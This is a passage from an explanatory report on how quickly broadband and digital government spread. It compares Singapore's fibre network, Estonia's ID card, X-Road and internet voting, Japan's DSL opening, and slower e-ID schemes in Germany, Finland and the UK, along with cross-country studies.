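Censorship can't explain why Singaporeans who were already online didn't upgrade to broadband, because the rules applied to dial-up as well. Ang, Zhou and Jiang note in *Lessons in broadband adoption from Singapore* that the country with the first nationwide broadband network was also the first to issue rules for censoring the internet. The OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet filtering, found that Singapore blocked very little by technical means and relied mainly on licences and the threat of legal action. The rules may have discouraged some local publishers, which would have made broadband a little less attractive.

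#### What changed

Between 2000 and 2003 the share of homes with any internet connection rose by 15 percentage points, while the share with broadband rose by 32. Much of the broadband growth therefore came from homes that switched from dial-up. Cheaper subscriptions were probably the main reason they switched, but many people had also tried broadband elsewhere first. According to IDA, 42% of residents aged ten and over used broadband somewhere in 2002, almost twice the share of homes that had it. Offices and schools may have introduced people to broadband, as internet cafés did in Korea. Prices fell in the same few years that people were trying broadband outside the home, so the surveys can't separate the two effects.

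Cost still mattered to the households that remained offline. In IDA's *Annual Survey on Infocomm Usage in Households and by Individuals for 2005*, 29% of households with a computer but no internet gave the cost of access as their main reason for being offline, more than gave any other reason. About 90% of households in private housing were online that year, compared with 59% in public housing.

### The fibre network

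In 2006, when perhaps half of homes had broadband, the government planned a new optical fibre network that would reach every building, because copper and cable lines were limiting speeds. The consultancy report *Telecoms, Mobile and Broadband in Brunei Darussalam and Singapore* (BuddeComm, 2007) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 billion.

The government designed the fibre network to avoid the weak competition of Singapore ONE. It split the business into three layers:

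- A company called OpenNet laid and owned the fibre, and had to offer it to all telecoms firms.
- An operating company ran the electronic equipment that sends data along the fibre, and sold capacity to retailers.
- Retailers sold subscriptions to households and competed on price and service.

A retailer could therefore enter the market without digging up a street. This worked reasonably well. The number of major providers doubled to four, according to *Singapore's gigabit dream arrives but with a catch*, published by Australia's state network company, nbn. The company was building a similar system, so it had an interest in praising Singapore's. But prices were also low, with 100-megabit-per-second plans starting at S$39 a month in late 2012.

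The separation was not complete. Techgoondu's *Opennet problems threaten to spoil Singapore's fibre broadband experience* (2012), a commentary on a local technology site, says that SingTel owned part of OpenNet and that OpenNet hired SingTel's contractors to lay the cables. It also criticises how OpenNet earned its money. The government paid OpenNet for each home it connected and telecoms firms paid it for using the lines, so a faulty line cost it little. A public subsidy tied to coverage gives the builder a reason to reach every home quickly but much less reason to make sure each connection works.

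#### Slower to build, quicker to fill

Singapore ONE was available to 98% of homes less than three years after the government announced it. The fibre network took about seven years, and GovTech's *History of internet in Singapore* (2021) dates nationwide coverage to 2013. Singapore ONE ran on existing lines, while OpenNet had to bring a new cable into each building and often into each flat.

Fibre reached a fifth of homes in about two years, before the network was finished. Singapore ONE had taken more than three years to reach that share, even though it covered nearly every home from its first year. Almost no homes had fibre in 2010. IDA's 2012 survey puts take-up at 3% of online resident households in 2011 and 25% in 2012, and the 2012 figure is about 21% of all resident households. *1 in 5 households in Singapore now on fibre broadband* (Siew, 2012) gives a similar count from OpenNet,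 with more than 250,000 households connected in December 2012, up from 100,000 at the start of the year.

TeleInfoToday (2012) reports that officials had admitted in 2011 that take-up was weak, and that little seemed to have changed a year later. The head of the operating company predicted that adoption would pick up from 2013, but Siew's figures show that it was already picking up during 2012.

Fibre's customers already had broadband, which gave it a big advantage over Singapore ONE. Between 2011 and 2012 the share of online homes using ADSL fell from 48% to 27%, almost exactly as much as fibre rose. These households had computers, paid a monthly bill and knew what they wanted a fast line for. Switching to fibre meant a new box on the wall and perhaps a lower bill. A forecaster who relied on fibre's adoption rate to predict how fast people would take up something they had never tried would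 expect adoption far too soon.

In a 2017 report, ITU counted about 1.1 million fibre subscribers, so most homes had probably switched to fibre by then. IMDA's *Driving Singapore's Connectivity Through Internet Speed* credits the network with keeping schools and businesses running during the pandemic, and says the country has "consistently built ahead of demand". IMDA, which succeeded IDA, is defending its own policy, but its claim about the pandemic is plausible because homes that already had fibre could move lessons and meetings online without waiting for an engineer. The agency is now upgrading the network to 10 gigabits per second, partly with AI in mind and again before most people need it.

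### Online government

Government services spread differently from broadband because the state could decide which tasks moved online. In 2003 it introduced Singpass, a single login that replaced residents' separate passwords for each government agency.

The share of internet users who carried out government transactions online rose soon afterwards, from 42% in 2003 to 56% in 2004, according to IDA's *Annual Survey on Infocomm Usage in Households and by Individuals for 2004*. This is weak evidence that the new login increased use, because almost every activity in the survey jumped that year. Searching for information rose from 64% to 82%, and downloading software from 43% to 62%. IDA had also stopped questioning every adult in a household and begun to interview one chosen at random, which probably accounts for part of the rise. In 2006, after IDA had changed the questionnaire again, the share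 making government transactions online was 37% among users aged 15 to 59.

Even so, dealing with the government was one of the more common things people did online. In 2005, about 57% of internet users had done so in the past year, or about a third of all residents aged 15 and over. Only 27% of internet users had ever bought anything online, probably because tax returns, unlike shopping, are compulsory. In the same survey, 46% of internet users had submitted a form online in the past year, and IDA gives income tax as its example.

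In 2006 only 21% of residents over 60 used the internet, and 6% of those users dealt with the government online, or roughly one older resident in eighty. Making any service online-only then would have shut out nearly a whole generation. This limits how fast a government can make digital services compulsory, however good its network is.

The pandemic gave people a much stronger reason to use Singpass. From 2020, visitors to shops, offices and other public places had to check in for contact tracing, and one way to do so was to scan a code at the door with the Singpass phone app. Someone who had logged in once a year to file a tax return now had a reason to open the app several times a day. Forecasters counting how often people opened Singpass in those months would have seen a surge, but much of it came from the check-in rule, so they could have learned little from it about how many people had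 given up paper forms.

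## How did Estonia get people to use digital identity and online services?

At first, Estonians mostly logged in to online public services with passwords from their banks. The state had its own digital identity (e-ID), a chip in the national ID card that people could use to log in and sign documents online, but for years few did. Vassil explains that each card comes with two codes. The first proves who the holder is, which is enough to look up a health record. The second is for signing, and the holder needs it to approve a payment or cast a vote.

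By August 2026, Estonians could vote, order prescriptions and apply for a marriage certificate from a laptop, according to The Irish Times' *Will you e-marry me?* (2026).

### From school computers to a compulsory card

According to the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that studies government, the Tiger Leap programme gave schools computers and internet connections between 1997 and 2000. It did little for adults. Only 28.6% of Estonians used the internet in 2000, and many couldn't afford a computer.

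In 2001 Estonia's two largest banks and two telecoms firms started Look@World, a project to teach adults to use computers and the internet. It spent 40 million kroons (about €2.6 million) over two years and taught more than 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of the adult population. The number of public internet access points rose from 200 in 2001 to about 700 in 2004.

Estonia's parliament passed the Digital Signatures Act in March 2000, which gave digital signatures the same legal force as ink ones. In 2001 the government launched X-Road, which lets its databases exchange information, and in January 2002 it issued the first ID cards.

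The fullest account of Estonia's ID card is Palginõmm's master's thesis, *Diffusion of the Estonian ID-card and Its Electronic Usage* (2016). The team that proposed the card in 1997 expected to need at least 15 months of preparation, but it took about four years, partly because politicians couldn't agree on whether to make the card compulsory. In 2001 the heads of two telecoms firms and two big banks, which would build on the card, wrote to the prime minister to warn against making it voluntary. The IT industry's association argued that nobody would write applications until enough people had cards, and that an optional card would never reach that number. Singapore's officials had made much the same argument for building a network before anyone used it. Estonia's politicians settled on a compulsory card in November 2001. Finland had chosen a voluntary card, and few Finns got one.

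### What X-Road does

Estonian agencies already had databases in 2001, each with its own technology and procedures. The agencies still keep their data separately, but X-Road gives them a common, secure way to query each other's databases over the internet.

When an Estonian police officer stops a car and checks its registration, the information comes from the vehicle register and the population register, which have no direct link. The officer logs in, and the system verifies the officer's identity and right to the information. It then sends encrypted queries to both registers and shows the answers together on the officer's screen. Each query leaves a time-stamped record, so an agency can later find out who looked at what. Vassil cites an estimate from the state's information authority that the same check on paper would occupy three officers for about 20 minutes. One officer now does it within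 seconds, and the driver doesn't need to carry the documents.

When a parent applies for parental benefit, the registers supply most of the information the parent would otherwise have to type into the form. Estonian law encourages this reuse of data by forbidding agencies to set up separate databases to collect the same information.

Agencies that join X-Road get ready-made login, access control and logging, and they can use other agencies' data if they share their own. About 10 institutions offered services through X-Road in 2003. By 2014 almost 900 did, and about 70% of them were public bodies.

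### Having a card and using it

The state made the ID card cheap and easy to get. An adult paid 150 kroons (€9.60) and a pensioner 25 kroons (€1.60), and two banks with 83% of the market between them handed out cards in their branches. Nobody faced a penalty for not having a card, and people could wait until their passport expired to get one. Estonia issued its millionth card in October 2006, when 87% of people aged 15 to 74 had one.

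In a January 2002 survey, the most likely applicants for the card were men under 35 with higher incomes who lived in Tallinn. But a year later the card was most common among people in their late sixties, and 54% of holders were women. Palginõmm suggests that older people take the law more seriously. The pensioners' discount probably helped too, and many people in their early twenties still had valid passports.

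The table compares Palginõmm's card figures with the share of income tax returns filed online and Vassil's figures for votes cast online. The 2010 tax figure comes from The Independent's *Nearly all Estonia's taxpayers file returns via net*.

| Year | Residents with a valid card (year end) | Cardholders who had ever used it online (year end) | Tax returns filed online | Votes cast online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
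| 2002 | 8% | 1% | 21% | not yet possible |
| 2005 | 60% | 3% | about 56% | 2% |
| 2007 | 73% | 9% | no figure | 6% |
| 2009 | 82% | 28% | no figure | 16% |
| 2010 | 86% | 36% | 92% | no election |
| 2011 | 87% | 42% | no figure | 24% |
| 2013 | 86% | 55% | no figure | 21% |
| 2015 | 82% | 71% | 95% | 31% |

By 2010, ID card ownership was close to its ceiling, which is below the full population because children under 15 don't need a card. The share of cardholders who had ever used the chip didn't reach half until 2013, more than eleven years after the first card was issued.

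Even the column for use overstates regular use, since it counts somebody who voted online once in 2005 and never used the chip again. At the start of 2016, 48% of cardholders had used it in the past year and 42% in the past six months. The 71% also depends on how valid cards are counted. About 763,000 people had used theirs by then, and Palginõmm's thesis contains two totals for valid cards. The smaller, 1.08 million, gives 71%, and the larger, 1.22 million, gives 62%.

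At the end of 2006, after five years, only 4% of cardholders had tried the chip and the project looked like a failure, though its growth rates were less discouraging. The number of people who had ever used the card roughly tripled in 2004 and grew 2.4-fold in 2005, as expected early in an S-curve. Growth slowed to 1.6-fold in 2006, which was worrying from such a low base, but returned to 2.4-fold in 2007.

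### Why people started using the chip

In the early years, Estonians had little reason to use their electronic ID cards. No software existed for the cards when the first ones were issued. A free program for signing documents, paid for by banks and telecoms firms, came out in October 2002, but it supported only Internet Explorer until 2007. Users also had to buy a card reader. Most importantly, most online services accepted the codes that banks gave their customers on a printed card, instead of the ID card. In a 2007 survey, half of the people who didn't use their e-ID said they had no need for it.

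From May 2007, the banks let customers transfer no more than 10,000 kroons (€640) a day with a password card. The limit fell to 5,000 kroons in 2008 and 3,000 (€191) in 2009. Anybody who wanted to send more needed an ID card or a PIN calculator, a small device that generates codes. Between May 2008 and June 2009, the ID card's share of log-ins rose from 6% to 10% at Swedbank and from 8% to 14% at SEB. In 2009, about 118,000 people used their ID card's chip for the first time, more than in any other year up to 2015.

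The effect of the first limit is hard to isolate because 2007 also brought cheap card readers, software that worked with Firefox, the first phone-based e-ID, and a wave of cyberattacks that made security a national topic. The two later cuts are better evidence because the number of new users kept rising after each.

In a 2008 information campaign, the state's information authority hoped to collect 50,000 digital signatures in five and a half weeks. It got 11,126, of which 18% came from people signing digitally for the first time. That is about 2,000 people, compared with 92,000 who first used the chip that year.

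Still, the banks put only gentle pressure on customers to switch to an e-ID. Password cards made up around 70% of log-ins at both banks in June 2009, and about 40% at Swedbank in 2016. Nordea, a smaller bank, offered no PIN calculators, so its customers needed an e-ID for any payment above €200. In 2016 about 65% of Nordea's customers mostly logged in with an e-ID, while 42% of Swedbank's sessions used one. These measures differ, and the banks may have had different kinds of customers, but the gap suggests that people switch faster when the old method can no longer do what they need.

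#### Faster tax refunds

Online tax filing began in 2000 and didn't depend on the ID card. In 2001 people filed 8.7% of income tax returns online. The share rose from about 10% to 90% in roughly eight years, much like broadband in Singapore. It reached 96.4% in 2020, according to ERR News' *More than 700,000 income tax returns were filed in 2020* (2020).

The main attraction was getting tax refunds sooner. Vassil reports that people who filed online got their refunds in less than a month, while those who filed on paper typically waited three to six. The Baltic Course, a regional business magazine, reports that in a year when 88% of returns were filed online, 96% of online filers due a refund got it within five working days. The advantage later shrank. ERR News' *Most income tax declarations have been submitted electronically* gives a first refund date of 26 February for online filers and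 19 March for the rest.

Prefilled forms also made filing easier. According to an official description copied in LittleSis' *e-tax Estonia and Country of Estonia have/had a hierarchical relationship*, a taxpayer checks the figures, corrects them if necessary and confirms, usually in three to five minutes. Some people have been able to file with one click since 2015, but that can't have mattered much for adoption because 95% of returns were already online.

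Tax filing got people used to online government but did much less to get them using the ID card, because many filers in the mid-2000s logged in through their bank. At Swedbank, the share of log-ins with password cards rose every February, when the tax season opened.

The two main accounts disagree about why people took up the e-ID. Vassil argues that they did so as more services became available, and shows that log-ins rose with the number of databases connected to X-Road. But both were growing over time, as were internet access and the number of cards, so the correlation is weak evidence. Palginõmm thinks the services can't have driven uptake because nearly all of them accepted other log-ins. The tax record supports Palginõmm, since tax filing became Estonia's most popular online service while most users logged in without the card.

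#### Signatures and phones

It took a court ruling to enforce the signature law. In 2003 an administrative court in Tallinn refused to accept a digitally signed document, and a higher court ruled that officials must treat digital signatures like handwritten ones. By 2014 people were signing digitally about 35 million times a year. Much of this was probably business use. Tarvi Martens, an expert on the card whom Palginõmm consulted, thought that people acting for companies were more likely to use an e-ID than private individuals. Companies also deal with the tax office several times a month, so a quicker log-in saves them more time.

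Mobile phones made digital identity more convenient for people who already had it, but brought in relatively few new users. In 2007 the telecoms firm EMT launched Mobile-ID, which works through a phone's SIM card and needs no card reader. Unlike the ID card, it had a monthly fee of about a euro. It had 600 users after a month, almost 35,000 active users at the end of 2012 and about 75,000 in 2015, when around half a million people were actively using an e-ID. On the state's main web portal, Mobile-ID's share of log-ins rose from 1% in 2008 to 10% in 2016, but Palginõmm's figures suggest that some of these users had simply switched from the card.

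### Internet voting

Internet voting began with the local elections of October 2005 and required an e-ID, so it got people to use their cards. The number of people using their chip for the first time rose from 369 in August to 5,574 in October, then fell to 646 in November. About 61% of the 9,317 online voters had never used the chip before. Elections were held only every year or two, so they couldn't build a habit of using the card by themselves.

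The voter downloads a program that encrypts the choice, then signs it with the second code. According to the election office's *Introduction to i-voting* on Valimised.ee, people can vote again as often as they like during the voting period, but only the last online vote counts, and a paper vote overrides it. Someone who buys or forces a vote therefore can't be sure it will count.

Vassil found that the habit of voting online lasted. Among online voters, 85% had also voted online in the previous election, while 69% of paper voters stayed with paper. Paper voters were much more likely to switch to voting online if voting on paper took more than half an hour, including the journey.

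Vassil also fitted a straight line to the first eight elections, in which the online share of votes rose by about 4.3 percentage points each time. Extending the line to the eleventh election, the European Parliament vote of May 2019, gives 46%, close to the actual 46.7%. For the fifteenth, the local elections of October 2025, it gives 63%, but Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025) counts 270,818 online votes out of 594,117, or 45.6%.

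The levelling off may be partly specific to local elections. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Public Distrust in the National Government in Estonia's 2025 Local Elections* reports that the share of votes cast online in these elections barely changed from 46.9% in 2021. In national elections it was still rising, from 44% in 2019 to 51% in 2023. The electoral committee had planned to allow voting on mobile devices for the first time in the next national election, in 2027, but the Supreme Court ruled this out in November 2026, according to ERR News' *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027 election* (2026). Voters can still prove their identity with a phone, but need a computer to vote.

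Adoption of online public services more broadly was also linear rather than S-shaped, according to *E-governance diffusion* (Solvak, Unt and colleagues, 2019), which analysed 2.1 billion X-Road log records from 2003 to 2015. Younger people adopted faster and reached a higher peak. One possible reason for the linear growth is that people need most public services rarely, so adoption depends more on life events than on word of mouth. For example, new parents apply for parental benefit when their baby arrives, regardless of what their neighbours do. If this is right, a logistic curve is a poor guide to the adoption of such services.

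### Did Estonia succeed because it had no old systems?

The Centre for Public Impact writes that Estonia rebuilt its government from scratch after independence in 1991 and modernised it "without using legacy systems". This popular explanation seems reasonable on its face, since a government without old software has nothing to maintain or migrate and no staff who prefer the old way. The World Bank's *e-Estonia* (2014) adds that Estonian leaders saw computers as a substitute for the workers and physical infrastructure the country lacked.

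The timing fits badly, though. Estonians began using the e-ID in large numbers around 2007, sixteen years after independence. By then the country had old systems of its own, including the banks' password card, which long delayed adoption of the ID card because it was familiar and worked well enough.

The government did not start from scratch either. Ministries had built their databases independently, which is the problem X-Road solved, and the Centre for Public Impact says this left some departments with better digital capabilities than others. Estonia had also invested in an institute of cybernetics since the 1960s, under Soviet rule, and the idea for an electronic ID card came out of that institute in 1994–95. Latvia and Lithuania regained independence in the same year with a similar Soviet inheritance, so a fresh start can't fully explain why Estonia is the famous case.

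Estonia had few legacy systems, and they were fairly new. Only 18 databases were connected to X-Road in 2003, and the state added about 15 a year. Countries with thousands of older databases would have far more to connect. Estonia also spent little, putting about 1% of its state budget into information technology between 1995 and 2003, compared with 2.5–4% in many other countries.

### Small size, political agreement and private banks

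Estonian officials tend to describe the country's small size as a reason to move fast. Former prime minister Taavi Rõivas called Estonia a small fish in a global ocean that had to be fast or get eaten. Researchers' accounts suggest that being small had a more practical advantage, because the people involved knew each other. Palginõmm notes that the same names recur in the card project's many working groups, and the Centre for Public Impact describes Estonia's system as relying more on personal networks than Finland's did. *It is Not Only Size That Matters* (Stephany, 2018) lists small size, a young population, trusted institutions and a need to renew old technology as the conditions that the Estonian case suggests.

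Political agreement on the general direction, though not on every step, seems to have mattered a good deal. Coalitions collapsed repeatedly between 1992 and 2003, but support for the digital agenda held because most parties connected it with joining the European Union and NATO. The strongest backers were right-wing reformers who wanted a small, efficient state. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, who was president from 2006 to 2016, says in Protiviti's *Digitizing democracy* that political will is the biggest issue governments face in going digital. He helped launch Tiger Leap, so he is not a neutral judge, but the usage figures support him in one respect, since no government cancelled the chip even though almost nobody used it for five years. From 2004, European Union money made it easier to persist by covering most of the spending on digital development.

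The most unusual part of Estonia's approach was the role of its banks, which helped found the company that manages the cards' certificates, paid for software, trained people and handed out cards. They did this partly out of self-interest, because secure online identification let them move business out of their branches. Palginõmm gives the private sector most of the credit for getting people to use the e-ID. Vassil calls the banks' role pivotal and says the change would have taken considerably longer if they had kept promoting the old codes alongside the card. The banks still accepted those codes for many years, which may be part of why the change took as long as it did.

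The banks also had influence because there were so few of them. Two banks had 83% of the market, so when the banking association lowered the limit on password cards, it affected nearly every account holder. In a country with hundreds of banks, the first bank to make payments less convenient would risk losing customers, so a regulator would probably have to impose the change on all of them at once.

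## Which conditions predicted fast adoption?

The successes of South Korea, Singapore and Estonia can't by themselves show what made adoption fast. Any policy the three countries shared will look like a cause, even if many slow countries had it too. To find out whether teaching adults to use computers speeds up adoption, for example, a researcher has to compare countries that taught them with countries that didn't, including countries where adoption was slow.

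The fastest countries can easily share a policy that has no effect on adoption speed. Suppose that 20 out of 30 governments train adults, and that training has no effect on speed. The chance that the three fastest countries all train adults is (20/30) × (19/29) × (18/28), or about 28%. If there were seven equally common and equally ineffective policies, we would expect all three countries to share about two of them.

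In their World Bank report, Kim and colleagues draw their recommended policies mainly from Korea because it was one of the most successful markets. These include grading buildings by their internet wiring, which Korea did too late to explain much of its broadband boom. They also studied Finland, France, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. By 2009 all seven countries had a national broadband strategy or were writing one, so having a strategy can't explain why some of them moved faster than others.

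### Japan before and after 2001

Japan is the most useful comparison because its broadband adoption went from slow to fast within about two years, while its people, housing and telephone lines stayed much the same. Kushida and Oh give broadband subscriptions per 100 people, alongside the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Year | Japan | South Korea | United States | OECD average |
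|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2001 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 2002 | 6.1 | 21.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 2003 | 10.7 | 24.2 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| 2004 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 2005 | 17.6 | 25.4 | 16.8 | 13.6 |

Japan's former telephone monopoly, NTT, was the main obstacle to fast broadband adoption. In 1999, start-ups began selling DSL, the family of technologies that includes ADSL. They had no lines of their own, so they needed to put equipment inside NTT's exchanges. The 1998 rules on connecting to NTT's network didn't cover this, and NTT delayed the start-ups and charged them high fees. NTT had invested about $9 billion in ISDN, the older and slower technology that Korea Telecom had also favoured.

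Hanaro could bypass Korea Telecom by using the wiring in apartment blocks, but the Japanese start-ups had no way around NTT until their government created one. In July 2000, worried that Japan was falling behind, the government set up an information technology strategy headquarters. In October the competition authority warned NTT about its treatment of DSL firms. The ministry then made NTT spell out its terms, rent out the lines into people's homes and lease its unused fibre cheaply. From 2001 a new commission heard disputes in public, and it ruled against NTT over the delays.

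DSL subscriptions rose more than fortyfold between December 2000 and June 2001, though only from about 10,000. The price war came later, in September 2001, when the technology company Softbank launched DSL at 2,400 yen ($22) a month, around half the going rate, and handed out free modems at train stations. This order suggests that the access rules started the growth and low prices then sustained it.

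Falling DSL equipment prices probably don't fully explain Japan's fast adoption. Equipment had become cheaper by the time Japan started, as it had in Korea, but firms in other rich countries presumably benefited from the same trend, and Japan still passed the OECD average in 2002 and the United States in 2003.

Opening NTT's network did not make broadband adoption as fast in Japan as in Korea, however. In its best year, Japan added 4.6 subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 8 in Korea in 2001 and 3.8 in the United States in 2005.

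Coverage was a poor predictor of take-up in Japan, too. Subsidies and state loans helped fibre reach 95% of metropolitan areas by the end of 2001, but only about 70,000 customers had fibre connections at the end of that financial year. The number reached 4.6 million in 2005, after competitors had forced prices down.

### Five Asian economies in 2002

An ITU study by Kelly and colleagues compared broadband in five Asian economies. The table also gives their figures for income and population density, and one large provider's monthly ADSL price where they report it.

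| Economy | Homes with broadband, 2002 | Income per head, 2001 | People per km² | Monthly ADSL price, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 43% | $9,400 | 482 | $30 |
| Hong Kong | 36% | $25,920 | 6,151 | $38 |
| Taiwan | 31% | $14,188 | 619 | no figure |
| Singapore | 20% | $24,740 | 6,055 | $111 |
| Japan | 16% | $35,990 | 340 | no figure |

Neither income nor population density predicts the ranking. The poorest economy ranked first, ahead of the richest, which ranked last. Hong Kong and Singapore were about equally densely populated, but Hong Kong had almost twice the take-up.

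Price fits the differences in adoption better, at least for the three economies with a price figure. SingTel's $111 was probably not the lowest broadband price in Singapore, since prices there had fallen sharply by 2002. But in July 2003, a given speed cost about nine times as much in Singapore as in Korea, according to Kushida and Oh's figures.

A low price wasn't enough, though. Telecom New Zealand charged $34, less than Hong Kong's provider, but New Zealand wasn't among the five economies with the most broadband per head. BT in Britain charged $41, less than the $50 BellSouth charged in the United States. Yet Britain had about 1.4 million broadband lines at the end of 2002 (Distaso, Lupi and Manenti, 2005, *Platform Competition and Broadband Uptake*), or roughly 2.3 per 100 people, a third of the American figure.

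Data from a single year can also hide the effect of price. Japan had the cheapest DSL in the world by 2002 and still had the lowest take-up of the five, because the price had only just fallen.

### The United States and Australia

The United States started selling broadband a year before Korea and had cable and telephone networks competing for most customers, but it still fell behind. Lee and Chan-Olmsted, in *Competitive Advantage of Broadband Internet*, say that DSL technology existed by the early 1990s, but that the regional telephone companies didn't market it aggressively until 1999, mostly because it threatened their sales of lines to businesses. Korea Telecom and NTT had the same worry, but in the United States no newcomer as disruptive as Hanaro or Softbank forced the telephone companies to move quickly.

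Demand may have differed too. In mid-2001 the average Korean internet user went online on 18.9 days a month, compared with 12.3 for the average American. But more frequent use could be as much a result of broadband adoption as a cause of it, because people with a fast flat-rate connection have less reason to ration their time online.

In 2009 Australia's government announced that it would build a national network itself, bringing fibre to about 90% of homes and workplaces within eight years. Cheng (2014), in *Transition of direct public policy toward broadband*, treats the project as part of a wider return to public financing, after two decades in which governments mostly left investment to private firms. A new government took office in 2013 and changed the design to reuse old copper and cable lines. The network was not declared complete until December 2020.

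Australia mainly provides evidence about coverage rather than adoption. The old telephone lines closed area by area as the new network arrived, so households had to move to it if they wanted to keep a fixed connection. Their take-up is therefore weak evidence of how attractive the new service was. The project suggests that a state can take longer to build a new network than private firms take to upgrade an old one, and that a change of government can force a redesign partway through. Australia's low density, 3 people per square kilometre, is a weaker explanation for the slow rollout than it appears, because 85% of its people lived in urban areas, compared with 82% in Korea.

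### What the cross-country studies found

Distaso and colleagues studied 14 European Union countries, using 158 quarterly observations from late 2000 to mid-2004. They measured take-up as the share of all telephone, cable, fibre and satellite lines that carried broadband. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal rivals. They calculated one index for the firms selling DSL and another for the split between DSL and all other technologies.

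Take-up was higher where the market was more evenly split between technologies and where it cost less to rent the former monopoly's lines. Competition among DSL firms made no detectable difference, and income per head had no clear effect.

The size of the competition effect is uncertain, with the coefficient on concentration across technologies ranging from −0.43 to −2.05 depending on the method. The largest estimates use past concentration in place of current concentration, to reduce the risk that take-up itself affects the result. By the study's coefficients, cheap line rental raises take-up only where the concentration index across technologies is below roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In early 2004 Germany scored 0.96 and Italy 0.89, so the model predicts no gain there from lower rental prices.

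France doesn't fit the headline result. Its index across technologies rose from 0.50 to 0.81 between 2001 and 2004, which should have slowed adoption, but its broadband lines grew twelvefold, from 340,000 to 4.1 million, as competition among DSL firms increased. One country can't overturn a regression, but France's figures look more like Japan's.

A larger study, *Competition enhancing regulation and diffusion of innovation* (2012), reached the opposite conclusion using data on 167 broadband markets over 11 years. Competition between firms on the former monopoly's DSL network sped up adoption, while competition between different technologies did not.

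The two studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they cover different places. Cable and DSL can compete only where there is a cable network, and many countries barely had one. Kim and colleagues report that cable carried 62% of broadband subscriptions in Bulgaria but 1% in neighbouring Turkey. In a country like Turkey, new firms could reach customers quickly only by using the telephone network.

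The stage of the rollout also matters. Making the former monopoly rent out its lines seems to help most at the start, when few other routes to customers exist. Smith, in *The impact of intra-platform competition on broadband penetration*, found that across 27 EU countries this requirement raised take-up, but less so where rented lines were already common, and that it partly crowded out rival networks. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) found that in local areas across the United Kingdom, firms using rented lines raised take-up only in the early years, while competition from cable continued to raise it.

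#### Income, density and price

Income strongly predicted broadband adoption worldwide, but much less so among rich countries. In September 2009, North America had 62.5 broadband subscriptions per 100 people, counting mobile connections, compared with 0.6 in South Asia. Distaso and colleagues found no clear income effect, but they compared only western European countries, whose incomes were too similar to reveal much.

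Lee and Brown (2013), in *Adoption Factors of Ubiquitous Broadband*, cite several earlier studies in which richer, better educated and more densely populated countries had more broadband. Using about 216 observations from 2004 and 2005, they also found that competition between technologies predicted adoption. But their model includes the number of personal computers and internet users as predictors, which are so closely related to broadband adoption that they may absorb the effects of income and education.

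The evidence on density is mixed. A 2003 study of 30 OECD countries by Bauer and colleagues, reviewed by Distaso and colleagues, found only two significant predictors, population density and a measure of how prepared people were to use information technology. An effect of density is plausible because dense housing makes each connection cheaper. But Singapore's slow start shows that density doesn't create demand.

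The same study found no significant effect of price or competition, but it used data only from 2001, when both were changing fast, as in Japan. Price is also hard to study because price and adoption affect each other. In Korea, for example, more subscribers also made lines cheaper.

#### Public money

Studies of government programmes disagree even more. Cheng's review includes Bauer and colleagues, who found no significant effect. It also includes Belloc and colleagues (2012), who studied 30 OECD countries from 1995 to 2010 and found positive effects both from helping firms build networks and from encouraging people to use them. They argue that programmes work best when support for building comes first, because encouraging demand achieves little where there is no network. But another study in the review argues that Korea did the reverse, moving from strong support for demand towards support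 for supply.

The effect of public money is hard to separate from the reasons governments spend it. Japan's government acted in 2000 because the country was behind. If many governments do this, spending will go together with low adoption, and a simple comparison will make useful programmes look useless. If governments instead fund rollouts that are already going well, the comparison can make programmes look more useful than they are. None of these studies reliably estimates how much each extra dollar would speed up a country's adoption of a technology.

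### Three digital identities that spread slowly

The regressions cover only broadband. For digital identity, the evidence comes from comparing Estonia with countries whose schemes struggled.

#### Finland

Finland's voluntary ID card had a chip from 1999, earlier than Estonia's, but few people got one. Finns could log in to many online services with codes from their banks, as Estonians did at first. Finland is therefore a good example of how an adequate old method can keep people from adopting a new one, rather than of slow digital government.

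#### Germany

Germany shows that giving people an ID card with an online function is not enough for fast adoption. Adults must have either an ID card or a passport. ID cards issued since November 2010 have a chip with an online function, and cards last no more than ten years, so nearly every valid card must have had the chip by the end of 2020. But only 9% of cardholders had used the online function in 2021, 10% in 2022 and 14% in 2023, according to *eID* (2023), a survey report by the German non-profit Initiative D21.

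Germany's share reached 25% in 2025, according to Initiative D21's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Digitalen Identitätengesetzes* (2026), a response to a draft law. Even that is probably too high for the whole population, because Initiative D21's *eGovernment MONITOR 2025* (2025) surveyed only internet users. At the end of 2015, when Estonia's card was about as old as Germany's was in 2025, between 62% and 71% of Estonian cardholders had used the chip. If the ceiling were 100%, Germany's growth between 2021 and 2025 would imply an r of about 0.3 a year, and going from 10% to 90% would take about 15 years.

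Defaults explain part of the difference. Estonian cards came with working codes, while German cardholders have to set a PIN first, and only 42% have done so. Among those who haven't, 23% said they didn't know how, 23% saw no benefit, and 17% couldn't find the PIN they needed to start. Of those who had a working PIN but had never used it online, 31% didn't know what they could use it for.

More uses for the card seem to have helped adoption recently. A speaker at a committee hearing of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, linked the rise to private firms that let people use the card to open accounts or activate mobile phone contracts. This resembles Estonia, where banks gave people a regular reason to use the chip.

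Germany is now trying again with a smartphone wallet called d-you. Parliament approved it in October 2026 for launch in 2027 (ntv, *Bundestag segnet Personalausweis fürs Smartphone ab*, 2026). Knebel (2026), in *Der Name war das Einfachste*, reports a survey in which 19% of respondents had heard of it.

#### The UK's Verify

The British government launched Verify as a single way for people to prove their identity when using public services online. In 2016 the government forecast 25 million users by 2020. Verify had 3.6 million by February 2019, according to *Investigation into Verify*, a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The watchdog projected about 5.4 million by 2020.

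Few services required Verify. The government had expected 46 to use it by March 2018, but only 19 did a year later, and people could access at least 11 of those in other ways. Only 48% of people who tried to prove their identity through Verify succeeded, compared with a forecast of 90%. Computer Weekly reported that the government had spent at least £154 million, or about £43 for each person who signed up.

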